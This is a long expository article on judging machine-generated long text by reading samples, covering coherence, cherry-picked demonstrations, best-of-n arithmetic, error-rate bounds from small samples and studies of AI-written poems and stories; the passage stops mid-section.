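# Judging Machine-Generated Long Text by Reading Samples

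## What fluency and coherence mean in a long text

People who build and study language models very often judge the models' writing by reading a few passages and saying whether they are fluent and coherent. Fluency is how grammatical and natural each sentence is on its own. Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together in meaning, so checking it requires reading more than single sentences, and sometimes the whole text.

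### One prompt, many texts

A model takes a request, or prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word, symbol or punctuation mark) that might come next. The program running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, until it draws a special token that means "stop". The complete text from one run is called an output. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) formally defines a model as a function f that assigns to each prompt p a probability distribution f(p) over finite strings of tokens. Each call returns one string y drawn from that distribution, written y ~ f(p), so two calls with the same prompt can return different texts.

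An evaluation of a model is a claim about f(p), usually for many prompts. "This model writes coherent stories" could mean that its stories are good on average, that 95 in 100 contain no contradiction, or that the worst ones are still usable. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A single good output shows only that the probability of a good output is above zero.

People who work with models every day know from experience that one output isn't enough to judge a model. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers, one of whom had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to bring out rare behaviour. Another complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". The paper also describes a model that named most of its characters Elara when asked repeatedly for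 a short biography of a made-up historical figure. Anyone who read just one of those biographies would have taken the name for an original choice.

### Two kinds of coherence

Local coherence is how well neighbouring sentences fit together. For example, a pronoun has someone to refer to, and "because" introduces an actual reason. Global coherence is the consistency of facts, characters, time and purpose across a whole text. The following invented letter has plenty of local coherence but little global coherence.

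> Dear Miriam,
>
> Thank you for your letter of 9 May. I was sorry to read that the roof is leaking again, and I have asked our builder, Tom Hale, to come and look at it. He repaired the chapel roof last autumn, and it has stayed dry ever since.
>
> You also asked about the rent. I will not raise it until your roof is finished. You have my word on that.
>
> The garden wall is a different matter, because it belongs to the council. They have promised to rebuild it this summer. Until then, please keep the gate shut, or the goats will be in your beans again.
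>
> Peter Hale expects the roof to take three days. He cannot start before July, since his scaffolding is in use elsewhere.
>
> The new, higher rent will apply from 1 June, and I enclose a form for your bank.
>
> Forgive me for the slow reply. Your letter of 23 May arrived while I was away.
>
> Yours sincerely,
> Edwin Marsh

Every sentence in Miriam's letter is correct English and follows naturally enough from the one before. But the letter has two dates, and the builder's first name changes. The broken promise is harder to see because it takes three sentences to establish: there will be no increase until the roof is finished, there will be no work on the roof before July, and there will be an increase on 1 June. Any two of these are compatible. An excerpt is a part of an output that a reader sees in place of the whole. If the letter is cut after the passage about the goats, each half makes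 a good excerpt.

A text can also be coherent without being fluent. Someone still learning English might write a letter to a tenant that has a mistake in every line but keeps every date, name and promise straight. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a 2015 analysis of summaries in which scores for language quality had almost no correlation with scores for how well the summary covered its source. Good language was necessary for good coverage but did not guarantee it. Coverage differs from coherence, so the result is only a warning against inferring one quality from another.

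In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories of about 10,000 words, one chapter at a time, using one of two kinds of memory. A second model then searched the stories for contradictions. It reported 9.2 per 10,000 words when the memory was a running summary of the plot, and 6.4 when the memory was a structured record of characters, past events and unfulfilled promises. The score for writing quality hardly changed, from 8.95 to 9.00, so a reader who judged by the quality of the prose would have had little reason to prefer either set.

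*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected stories from a range of models on 2,000 prompts that asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words, and sorted the contradictions in them into five categories and nineteen subtypes. Errors of fact and time were the most common. In one story, a doctor measures blood pressure with a stethoscope. In another, a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone. In a third, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

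Conflicting statements like those in the last example don't always make a text globally incoherent. In a thriller about a stolen identity, the two names would be part of the plot. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) explains the distinction that narrative scholars draw between the fabula, which is the chronological sequence of events, and the discourse, which is the way the text tells them. A novel may open with a funeral and end with a wedding, or have a lying narrator, and still have a consistent fabula. A text lacks global coherence when a reader cannot reconstruct a consistent set of events and intentions behind it, or can do so only by inventing explanations that the text gives no reason to accept.

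Researchers also define incoherence differently. The instructions in *Frankentext* (2025), which builds stories from random text fragments, list incoherence of plot, character, space, theme and surface. "Surface" includes malformed sentences, which belong under fluency as defined above. The instructions count a story as incoherent only if its problems seriously hinder a reader's understanding of the main narrative. By that standard, the story with the Victorian iPhone might still count as coherent.

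### How long is long, and why there is no answer key

Long text here runs from several paragraphs to a book. The shortest texts are about the length of the landlord's letter, which is long enough for a statement to contradict one that isn't next to it. Wan and Chen go up to 100,000 words, and *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) sets tasks of 5 to 500 chapters, including novels and diaries. Some models still have trouble reaching the requested length. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in one go, 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within a fifth of the target, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

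As a text gets longer, the number of places where it can fail grows at a different rate for each of the two kinds of coherence. A text of n sentences has n − 1 joins between neighbours. If each sentence states one fact, the text also has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of facts that might conflict, or 45 pairs for ten sentences and 4,950 for a hundred. Conflicts that need three facts, like the one about the rent, add to this total. Wan and Chen similarly argue that the burden of staying consistent grows faster than the text, since every new passage has to agree with everything already established. But the errors that Li and colleagues counted rose only about in proportion to length, perhaps because most pairs of facts in a story are unrelated.

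The number of contradictions in a typical long story is hard to determine. Li and colleagues report 0.11 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 with reasoning, the best of the 2025 models they tested, and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On an adapted version of the same measure, Wan and Chen report 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna when it writes the story in a single call. The two checking procedures probably differ in how many contradictions they catch or how readily they flag a passage as an error, since a later model is unlikely to contradict itself about fifty times as often as GPT-5. The figures are therefore useful for comparing systems within one study but doubtful as absolute rates.

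For some tasks, an evaluator can get around such difficulties by comparing the output with a reference text, which is a human-written text on the same prompt. Two translations of the same weather report, for example, should look much alike. A long text has no single correct version to compare against. *GEIS* (2026), a paper on generating long articles, notes that an article can be valid under several different outlines. More generally, Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a limited number of reference texts cannot capture the range of acceptable outputs, and that comparison becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended.

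The landlord's letter shows that similarity to a reference text can be a very misleading measure of quality. Many good letters could answer Miriam, and most would share few phrases with one another. Changing "1 June" to "1 September" would fix the broken promise but barely change the letter's word overlap with any reference text. Reference texts are still useful in a more limited way, as examples of what a competent person does with the same prompt.

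One overall score is also unlikely to replace the answer key. Liu and colleagues advise against pursuing a single benchmark for narrative quality and prefer separate measures for separate attributes. Coherence was not always one of the attributes evaluators measured. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) counted the criteria that papers at two 2018 conferences had asked human readers to judge. Fluency was the most common, with thirteen uses, while coherence was not among the seventeen criteria that appeared more than once. Many systems of that time handled small, isolated tasks, so the omission did less harm than it would now.

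### Evaluation by inspection

Without an answer key, the obvious way to judge a text is to read it. In evaluation by inspection, a paper or product announcement includes a few outputs and its own comments on their quality. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted one story by an unreleased model along with its prompt, which asked for a metafictional short story about AI and grief. He wrote that it "got the vibe of meta fiction so right", as quoted on the podcast of Project Narrative (2025), a narrative-studies group at Ohio State University. Reactions were divided. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* quotes Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, who looked ahead from this short story to "vast, epic tales spanning a thousand pages". He was generalizing from one output to what the model usually does, and from a short text to a very long one, where far more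 can go wrong.

A few months later, OpenAI used the same method in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), which credits the new model with writing of "literary depth and rhythm" and invites readers to compare it with an older one. The Chinese-language edition, *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), prints a full poem from each model about a widow in Kyoto who keeps finding her late husband's socks, so readers can judge for themselves. The comment below the poems praises the newer one's imagery and stronger ending, and finds the older one more conventional in structure and rhyme. A footnote adds that OpenAI used the better of two older models' answers, which favors the older side. OpenAI does not explain there how it picked the GPT-5 poem, and picking the best of several would make the model look better than it usually is.

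Inspection is still useful. One excellent story is evidence that a model can write one, and is enough where people had thought this impossible. Inspection also helps evaluators discover errors that nobody had thought to count. For example, standard metrics don't check whether a model keeps naming its heroines Elara, so someone has to read several stories to notice the pattern. Van der Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which experts who looked for problems in texts found some that general readers had missed. In experiments by Reif and colleagues, participants who saw a plain list of outputs identified specific differences between two sets more accurately than those who saw a diagram merging them, although the diagram was better for judging how varied a set was.

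Many users also trust their own reading because published scores leave out things they care about. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people. 82% said they tried models out on their own prompts, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came through social media, so the habit is probably less common among other users. Still, a person can find out whether a model's style suits their work only by reading its output.

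Inspection is most useful when the people reporting it are modest about what it shows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included a largely qualitative section in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. According to an outside summary, *Section 7*, the section presents staff members' observations of the model as illustration rather than evidence.

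Every evaluation of generated text, from two printed poems to a study with hundreds of readers, requires someone to decide which outputs to show, how many, and how much of each. Someone must also choose the readers, who may be the model's own makers, paid strangers or professional editors, and word the question they answer. Readers asked "Is this well written?" will look for different things than readers asked "Does anything here contradict anything else?" Evaluations also differ in what the readers know about the source of the text. For the Kyoto poems, OpenAI showed one complete output on each side, and its own staff judged them on literary merit, knowing which poem came from the model they were about to sell.

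## How the choice of samples changes the impression

### Ten tries at a unicorn story

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. GPT-2 is far weaker than today's models, but its launch is still a useful case because OpenAI disclosed a good deal about how it picked its examples. The best-known example starts from a human-written prompt about scientists in the Andes who find a herd of unicorns that speak perfect English. GPT-2 continued it as a news report of about 340 words that quoted an evolutionary biologist named Jorge Pérez.

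*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) captions GPT-2's unicorn story "Cherry pick of 10 samples", meaning that GPT-2 wrote ten continuations and the researchers printed one. Cherry-picking means presenting outputs chosen for their quality as if they were typical. The caption avoids this by disclosing the selection, but readers lose that information if someone copies the story without it. Even the chosen story has inconsistencies. The unicorns have a "distinctive horn" in the first sentence and four horns in the second, and they are new to science, yet their discovery solves a mystery almost two centuries old.

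In a footnote to its GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI admitted to having "hand-chosen these samples" and to "some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed them "not too unrepresentative". "Meta" presumably refers to a second round of choosing, in which OpenAI decided which of its picked texts to publish. It also wrote that getting a good sample took a few tries. On topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, GPT-2 seemed to write something reasonable about half the time, though OpenAI did not define "reasonable". On technical or esoteric topics, it could do badly. The model's most famous story, about talking unicorns, came from an unusual prompt, and OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-2 paper that quality was generally lower on such prompts.

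The paper also prints continuations of randomly chosen web pages, labelled as not cherry-picked, which give readers a fairer picture. In one of them, a Captain Dall is born "in 1829 during the Revolution" and joins the army in 1836, aged about seven. A commenter in the Tildes forum thread *Better language models and their implications* pointed to 500 random samples that OpenAI had also posted, and found some of them clearly worse than the showcase texts but still very impressive.

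In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each of eight combinations of model size and setting, roughly two million texts in all. It offered them for research on bias, detection and misuse, but they also help counter cherry-picking. Anyone can pick outputs at random to see what the model usually produces, then compare them with OpenAI's unicorn story.

### The arithmetic of the best of n

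Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is good and someone generates n outputs independently. The chance that all n are bad is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of getting at least one good output is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1 and n = 10, this is about 65%, so someone who tries ten times will usually get at least one good example from a model that fails nine times in ten.

| Outputs generated (n) | Chance of a good one if p = 0.01 | if p = 0.1 | if p = 0.5 | Average position of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
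|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 88% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2.51 |

A good text chosen from ten is weak evidence of a high p. A model with p = 0.5 is almost certain to produce at least one good text in ten tries, and a model with p = 0.1 does so 65% of the time, so seeing one favors the better model by a factor of only about 1.5. A good text drawn at random is stronger evidence, favoring the better model by a factor of five, because the two models produce a good text 50% and 10% of the time.

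The last column of the table covers quality that varies by degree. If quality is normally distributed, the best of ten outputs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 94% of the model's outputs. Choosing from a hundred outputs instead of ten adds less than one standard deviation, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Choosing the best samples can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model's stories average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, while another's average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten stories from the first model will score about 8.1, and the best of ten from the second about 7.5, even though the second model is usually better. Showing the best of ten from each uses the same procedure for both but favors the model whose quality varies more.

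These figures assume the chooser can recognize quality. If the chooser's scores correlate with true quality at r, and both are normally distributed, the average gain from ten tries falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 1.54 × r. A chooser who skims the openings of long stories may have a high r for fluency but a low one for global coherence. The chosen story will then tend to be more fluent than the others but contradict itself about as often. Readers who skim the same way will still be impressed, because the chooser selected for the qualities they notice.

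### Poems with and without a chooser

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, measured how much the choice of samples matters. In their first study, thirty people recruited online each continued a poem from two given lines. A smaller version of GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on professional poets' work, continued the same lines. The researchers chose ten of the machine's poems from those that showed some mark of poetry, such as rhyme or repetition. Readers saw ten pairs of poems, each about forty words long, and could earn €0.50 for telling the human poem from the machine's. They were right 50.21% of the time, about what guessing would give.

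The second study set the full GPT-2 against professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. For each opening, GPT-2 produced several poems. One group of readers saw the poem that the two researchers agreed was the best, and another group saw a poem drawn at random from the same outputs. Readers of the chosen poems identified the human poet in 5.37 pairs out of ten on average. That is too close to five to tell from guessing, though the statistics do not rule out a slight ability. Readers of the random poems got 6.55 right, clearly better than chance. (One sentence in the results swaps the two conditions, but the scores leave no doubt about which is which.)

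Separate readers, asked which poem in each pair they liked more, preferred the human poem 62.3% of the time when it was paired with a hand-picked machine poem and 66.9% of the time when it was paired with a random one. Telling them which poem came from the machine made no clear difference. Hand-picking therefore had a modest effect on which poems readers liked and a larger effect on whether they could spot the machine's. The claim in the paper's subtitle that "people cannot differentiate AI-generated from human-written poetry" held in the second study only for poems the researchers had picked by hand.

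Jimpei Hitsuwari and colleagues at Kyoto University found that AI-generated haiku, which are very short Japanese poems, received higher ratings when people had chosen which ones to include. As Jiji Press reported in *AIとの共作、プロ上回る 俳句評価で実験* (2022), 385 people rated haiku for beauty on a seven-point scale. Some were by established poets, including Kobayashi Issa and Takahama Kyoshi, and the others came from AI Issa-kun, a haiku program developed at Hokkaido University. The program's unselected haiku, which were drawn at random according to Univ Journal, averaged 4.14. Those selected by people with up to four years' haiku experience averaged 4.56, and the poets' haiku averaged 4.15.

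For the winning haiku, which news reports described as a collaboration between people and AI, the people only chose among haiku the program had written. Their selection raised the program's score by about 0.4 points, enough to move it from level with the poets to ahead of them. In its Japanese press release, Kyoto University (2022) points out that the choosers and most of the raters were amateurs. Selection is effective because choosers and raters have similar tastes, and the researchers allow that experts might judge quite differently. Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022) also reports that people unconsciously gave lower scores to the haiku they took to be the machine's.

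In a later experiment, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5, another model since superseded, for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it produced for each. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling these from real poems by the same poets, and tended to like them better. This result cannot come from picking the best outputs, because nobody picked them. One of the "Chaucer" poems was simply lines from the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, which a person choosing poems would presumably have rejected.

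The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the conclusion that the poems were indistinguishable. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) proposes a rule that can be applied without any skill in reading poetry. It attributes a poem to ChatGPT if the poem is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly. Davis wrote it after reading those same poems, so that figure is somewhat inflated, but the rule also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in a published anthology as human. ChatGPT's poems closely resembled one another. For example, all five "Eliot" poems contain the word "city" or "cityscape". Davis expects readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

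Davis also quotes poems, and he too is selective. He describes his three side-by-side pairs as characteristic rather than random, and an appendix collects "particularly terrible lines". The worst lines are no more representative than the best. The rule is stronger evidence than the quotations because it covers the whole collection.

All these texts are short, so applying the results to stories or reports is an inference. Köbis and Mossink leave longer texts to later research. Wan and Chen report 5.4 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna. As a rough estimate, if contradictions were scattered evenly and independently at that rate, a 1,000-word story would have a 58% chance of containing none, and someone with ten tries would almost certainly get one without contradictions. For a 10,000-word story the chance would be about 0.5%, and ten tries would raise it to only 4%. Real contradictions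 probably cluster, so contradiction-free long stories should be more common than this estimate suggests. Even so, a flawless short sample is a poor guide to the quality of longer texts.

Choosing among long texts is also hard work, since finding the most consistent of ten 10,000-word stories means carefully reading as much text as a novel. Choosing could therefore affect global coherence less in long texts than in poems while still strongly affecting style, but none of these studies tested this.

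### Choices that are harder to see

A developer who prints the first output for every prompt can still be selective by choosing the prompts. Going by OpenAI's own estimate, a page of GPT-2 samples about Brexit and *The Lord of the Rings* would have looked far better than a page about something technical. Some prompts also hide particular faults. In metafiction, the genre of Sam Altman's example, readers expect the narrator to break the illusion and may mistake a slip for a deliberate device. To guard against this, an evaluator can fix the list of prompts before seeing any outputs, or draw it at random, as the GPT-2 researchers did with their web pages.

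Decoding settings are the rules by which the program draws each token from the model's probabilities. GPT-2's samples used top-k with k = 40, so the program considered only the forty most probable tokens at each step. A different rule gives different text from the same model, which is why OpenAI's large release included outputs with and without this cut-off. It is fine to use a good setting and name it, but someone who tries ten outputs at each of five settings and prints the best has picked from fifty. The best of fifty comparable outputs lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

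The choice of human text for comparison matters as much as the choice of machine text. Köbis and Mossink acknowledge that their first study favored GPT-2 by matching it with untrained writers who had only a few minutes. Davis makes a similar point about the human poems that lost to ChatGPT. Most were difficult, and few of the poets had aimed at a mass audience, so he suspects that Longfellow, Kipling or Dorothy Parker would have pleased readers more. The choice can also favor the human side. The haiku by established poets came from a *saijiki*, a reference book of season words with model poems, so they had already been selected from the poets' work. That selection makes it more impressive that a program's random output scored level with them on average.

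Researchers sometimes filter whole test sets, which readers can't tell from the final scores alone. In *StoryER* (2022), Chen, Vo and colleagues trained an automatic metric, a program that scores text without a human reader, to predict which stories people will like. To test it, they had eight people rate each of 400 stories from a Reddit writing forum, then kept the 200 on which the raters disagreed least. For a second test, they generated another 400 stories by machine and asked raters to guess whether a human or a machine had written each one. They kept only stories that "deceive the annotators", reasoning that these had no serious coherence problems.

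The researchers filtered out incoherent stories because they wanted to study what readers enjoy, and a story that falls apart gives little opportunity for that. But the filtering changes what the results mean. The metric's scores correlated at 0.58 with the ratings of the human-written stories, but those were stories on which people agree, and the correlation would probably be lower for stories they disagree about. On the machine-written stories that had passed for human, the correlation was 0.34. Chen and colleagues also used an older collection of machine stories, which still had coherence problems and whose ratings focused on them. On that collection, the same metric's correlation was only 0.19, against 0.73 for a metric built to detect incoherence. The filtered set would not have exposed that weakness. It also can't be used to estimate how often the story generator produced nonsense,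 because those stories had been removed.

Selection also affects tests with pictures. *Judging AI-generated paintings* generated several candidates for each original painting in its identification test and kept those without conspicuous flaws that would immediately reveal them as machine-made. It did not keep complete generation logs. Such a test measures how well people detect the machine's more convincing pictures, and without a count of the rejects, nobody can infer how well people would detect its ordinary ones.

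### The computer that wrote a book

The clearest early case is a book from 1984, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, which its publisher sold as "the first book ever written by a computer". The credited author was Racter, a program by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter that combined words at random, subject to rules of grammar and some restrictions on which words made sense together. Chamberlain writes in the introduction that the book is "completely unedited" apart from a spelling check.

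Racter may well have written the sentences in *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, but *Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman's Beard* (Henrickson, 2021) shows that Chamberlain selected and ordered the passages, and that the artist Joan Hall made collages to go with them. In one passage, Racter's text jumps between electrons, neutrons, cats, dogs and a broken mirror. Hall combined these in one picture of a dog chasing a cat toward a mirror, with atoms glowing in both animals' bodies. Much of the coherence a reader finds on that page comes from her picture. Repeated names and phrases also help, since readers can build a plot or a character from them.

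Henrickson also quotes A. K. Dewdney, a columnist for *Scientific American*, who once watched students program a computer to imitate the poet E. E. Cummings. It printed "about a bushel of poetry", almost all of it terrible, and years later Dewdney could remember one good line. He concluded that something fairly impressive is bound to appear by chance sooner or later. In terms of the formula, p was tiny and n was large. Nobody can now estimate p or n for Racter, because the code that generated the book appears to be lost, and Chamberlain and Etter saw no need to document how they made it.

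### When a chosen sample is the right one

Judging a model by selected samples is often reasonable, because people who write with one seldom accept the first output. They ask again, compare the results and keep the version they like, so the best of several outputs fairly represents what they end up with. Köbis and Mossink liken choosing the best poem to using GPT-2 as a writing aid, and drawing one at random to using a chatbot or an automated account whose text nobody screens. On this view, *The Policeman's Beard* is a good book by two programmers, an artist and a program, but its introduction is misleading.

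The reply works if the samples in the demonstration were chosen much as users would choose them. Someone writing to a landlord might generate three letters but is unlikely to generate fifty. The developer's staff may also be better at choosing than customers are, or more patient. The haiku study was realistic in this respect because amateurs did the choosing. Users can also choose well only where they can judge the text. Someone who asks for ten essays on an unfamiliar subject can pick the most readable one but has little way to tell which is the most accurate.

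A developer who shows chosen samples for this purpose should therefore state how many outputs it generated for each one, including those from prompts and settings it abandoned. It should also say who chose the samples, what they were looking for, how much of each candidate they read, and whether anyone edited the chosen text. The amount of reading matters because users will have to do the same reading to get the same result. The caption under the unicorn story gives the number of tries and the decoding setting, which is more than many later announcements offer, but it doesn't give the chooser's reasons. Printing a randomly drawn output beside the chosen one would take almost no effort and be very informative, since the difference between the two shows how much of the quality came from the choosing.

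When text is sent out unread, the best sample doesn't show how bad the rest may be. If a housing association has a model write 1,000 letters and posts them all, its tenants get the worst letters as well as the best. If quality is normally distributed, the worst of the 1,000 will be, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. If one letter in a hundred gives the wrong rent, about ten tenants will receive one, however good the sample letter in the brochure was.

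## What a small set of texts can and cannot show

Suppose a housing association is considering using a model to write its letters to tenants. It draws ten of the model's letters at random, and an employee checks every line. All ten are correct. The association wants to know how many mistakes to expect in the next 1,000 letters.

### Ten letters without a mistake

If the model gets a share p of its letters wrong, the chance that n independent letters are all correct is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails one time in ten will still produce ten correct letters in a row 35% of the time, so ten correct letters can't rule out a failure rate of 10%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a sample with no errors would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives this bound as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For larger samples it is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians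 call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Outputs checked, none of them faulty (n) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The ten correct letters could therefore have come from a model that gets one letter in four wrong. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the association would have to check 299 letters and find no mistakes. If it checks 100, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.0% with no mistakes and 4.7% with one.

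These bounds assume that the checker catches every failure. If the checker notices only half of the faulty letters, the bound on the real error rate is about twice as high. This matters most for contradictions that are easy to miss, like the broken promise in Miriam's letter. The bounds also apply only to the kind of prompt in the sample, so ten good letters about roof repairs give no bound on the error rate in letters about eviction.

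A small sample is much more likely to reveal a common fault than a rare one. If a fault affects half of a model's outputs, a random sample of ten will miss it only about once in a thousand tries. A single faulty output also refutes the claim that the model never makes mistakes.

### One story and 750 raters

Evaluators often want to know how good a model's texts are on average, or whether one model writes better than another. They usually collect scores from many raters, but the raters may all have read the same few texts, so the sample of texts can be small even when there are many scores.

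In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of testing people on a few words or sentences and drawing conclusions about language in general, as if any other words would have given the same result. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment Clark used. One experimenter believes that people do better with nouns than verbs at some task, such as spelling. She picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter believes the opposite, picks other words, and finds a significant advantage for verbs. In fact, nouns and verbs as a whole do not differ. Each experimenter correctly measured a difference between two particular lists of words, and testing more people would only have made both more confident.

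The same thing happens with stories, and a simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose each score is the sum of three parts: the average quality of the source, the amount by which this text is better or worse than that average, and the amount by which this rater's opinion differs from other people's. The second part has standard deviation s_T across texts, and the third has standard deviation s_E across raters. If k texts each get scores from m different raters, the variance of the source's mean score is

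s_T²/k + s_E²/(km).

The first term shrinks only when the evaluator adds texts, while the second shrinks as the total number of ratings, km, grows. Suppose s_T = 0.5 and s_E = 1, so raters disagree about a story more than the stories differ from one another. The table shows how the standard error for 750 ratings depends on the number of texts they cover. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and measures how far the mean score typically lies from the source's true average.

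| Texts (k) | Raters per text (m) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 75 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.08 |
| 250 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 750 | 1 | 0.04 |

Dividing the spread of the scores by the square root of 750 gives a standard error of about 0.04 for every row of the table, but this treats all 750 ratings as independent. That is right if each rating is of a separate text, but if they are all of one text, 0.04 understates the standard error of the model's mean score by a factor of more than ten. If the model happened to write a story half a point better than its average, all 750 scores would rise by half a point and their spread would stay the same. The spread then reflects only the raters' disagreement, so 0.04 is the standard error of the mean score for that one story.

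Now suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models by showing one story from each to 750 raters. With the values above, the naive analysis would produce a statistically significant difference about 89% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This is consistent with Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, where the false positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

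### Stan, Mary and the eight-year-old witness

Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, found the same problem in experiments that used people as test material. Several studies had tested whether mock jurors believe child witnesses less than adults. Some found that they do, some found no difference, and others found that they believe children more. Most of these studies had shown jurors a single child and a single adult, so they measured whether one particular child was more convincing than one particular adult. When Wells and two colleagues used fourteen eight-year-olds, fourteen twelve-year-olds and fourteen adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups.

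Wells and Windschitl argue that a study using one individual to represent each group has a functional sample size of one, however many participants it has. It can yield a significant result in the wrong direction, which they call a diametrical error. In their example, adults are more credible than children on average, but the two groups overlap by about half. A randomly chosen child is more credible than a randomly chosen adult 10.7% of the time. Adding jurors makes this error more likely because it makes the misleading difference between the two individuals easier to detect.

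Using two texts from each source is only a modest improvement. Even if the sources do not differ, there is a one in three chance that both texts from one will rank above both texts from the other. With five from each, the chance that all the texts from one source will rank above all those from the other falls below 1%.

Specialists overlook the problem too. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of an invented study, in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions, and asked them to list any flaws. When the description referred to "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15% of the faculty members who replied mentioned that the study needed more men and women. When it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% did. In another of their examples, shoppers keep a greater distance from a man than from a woman, which sounds like a finding about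 gender until the two are called Stan and Mary. Naming the specific texts helps in the same way when judging generated text. "Readers preferred the human story" sounds more general than "readers preferred Anna's story about the lighthouse to the one GPT-5 wrote on Tuesday".

### Two hundred stories and one poem

In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by collecting a large pool of texts. They had 100 German students each write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave the same topics to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. 380 people each read one story drawn at random from the 200. In the formula, k was 100 for each source and m was about two.

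Readers felt more absorbed in the students' stories, which scored 4.90 on a seven-point scale against 4.65 for ChatGPT's. They rated the two sets about equally for novelty, enjoyment and how thought-provoking they were. The researchers looked for an explanation for the difference in absorption. They found that the students used more personal pronouns, especially "I" and "me", and that stories with more of these pronouns absorbed readers more. A study with one story from each source could not have tested this, because any two stories differ in many ways.

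The evidence for a difference in absorption is fairly weak, however. The p-value was 0.042, so a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the sources were equally absorbing. The analysis treated all 380 readers as independent, though on average two of them read each story. If stories varied half as much as readers' opinions of them, as in the example above, the true standard error would be roughly a tenth larger, which could push the p-value above the usual limit of 0.05. The same analysis would have been far more misleading if there had been only two stories, each read by 190 people.

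At the other extreme, *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2025) states in its abstract that its sample is one poet and one poem. Holyoak compared a poem of his own with one by GPT-5. A line from a television drama had inspired his poem, and he put the same line in GPT-5's prompt. He took three and a half months to write his poem, while GPT-5 took less than a minute. Two expert poets read both poems without being told which was which, and both identified GPT-5's and found it blander and more conventional.

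Two people guessing at random would both be right a quarter of the time, so the experts' correct identifications are weak evidence on their own. Their reasons are more useful because they point to features that a larger study could count, such as variety of stanza form. Holyoak also describes how he wrote the poem, including a house fire, a patch of sea grass in Sweden and months of being stuck, which a study of 200 texts could hardly do. But his wider conclusion, that human and artificial creativity differ in their underlying processes, rests mainly on his arguments about emotion and consciousness. The two poems illustrate that conclusion but don't test it. He also chose the human poem himself, after writing it, and reports only one attempt by GPT-5.

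### Mangoes, peaches and the wording of a prompt

Ball and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied Clark's argument to claims about what GPT-4 could do. They gave it simple tasks with one correct answer, such as counting how often "mango" appears in a list of mangoes and peaches. For each version of a task they ran 500 trials with freshly generated lists, collecting about 37,000 responses in all.

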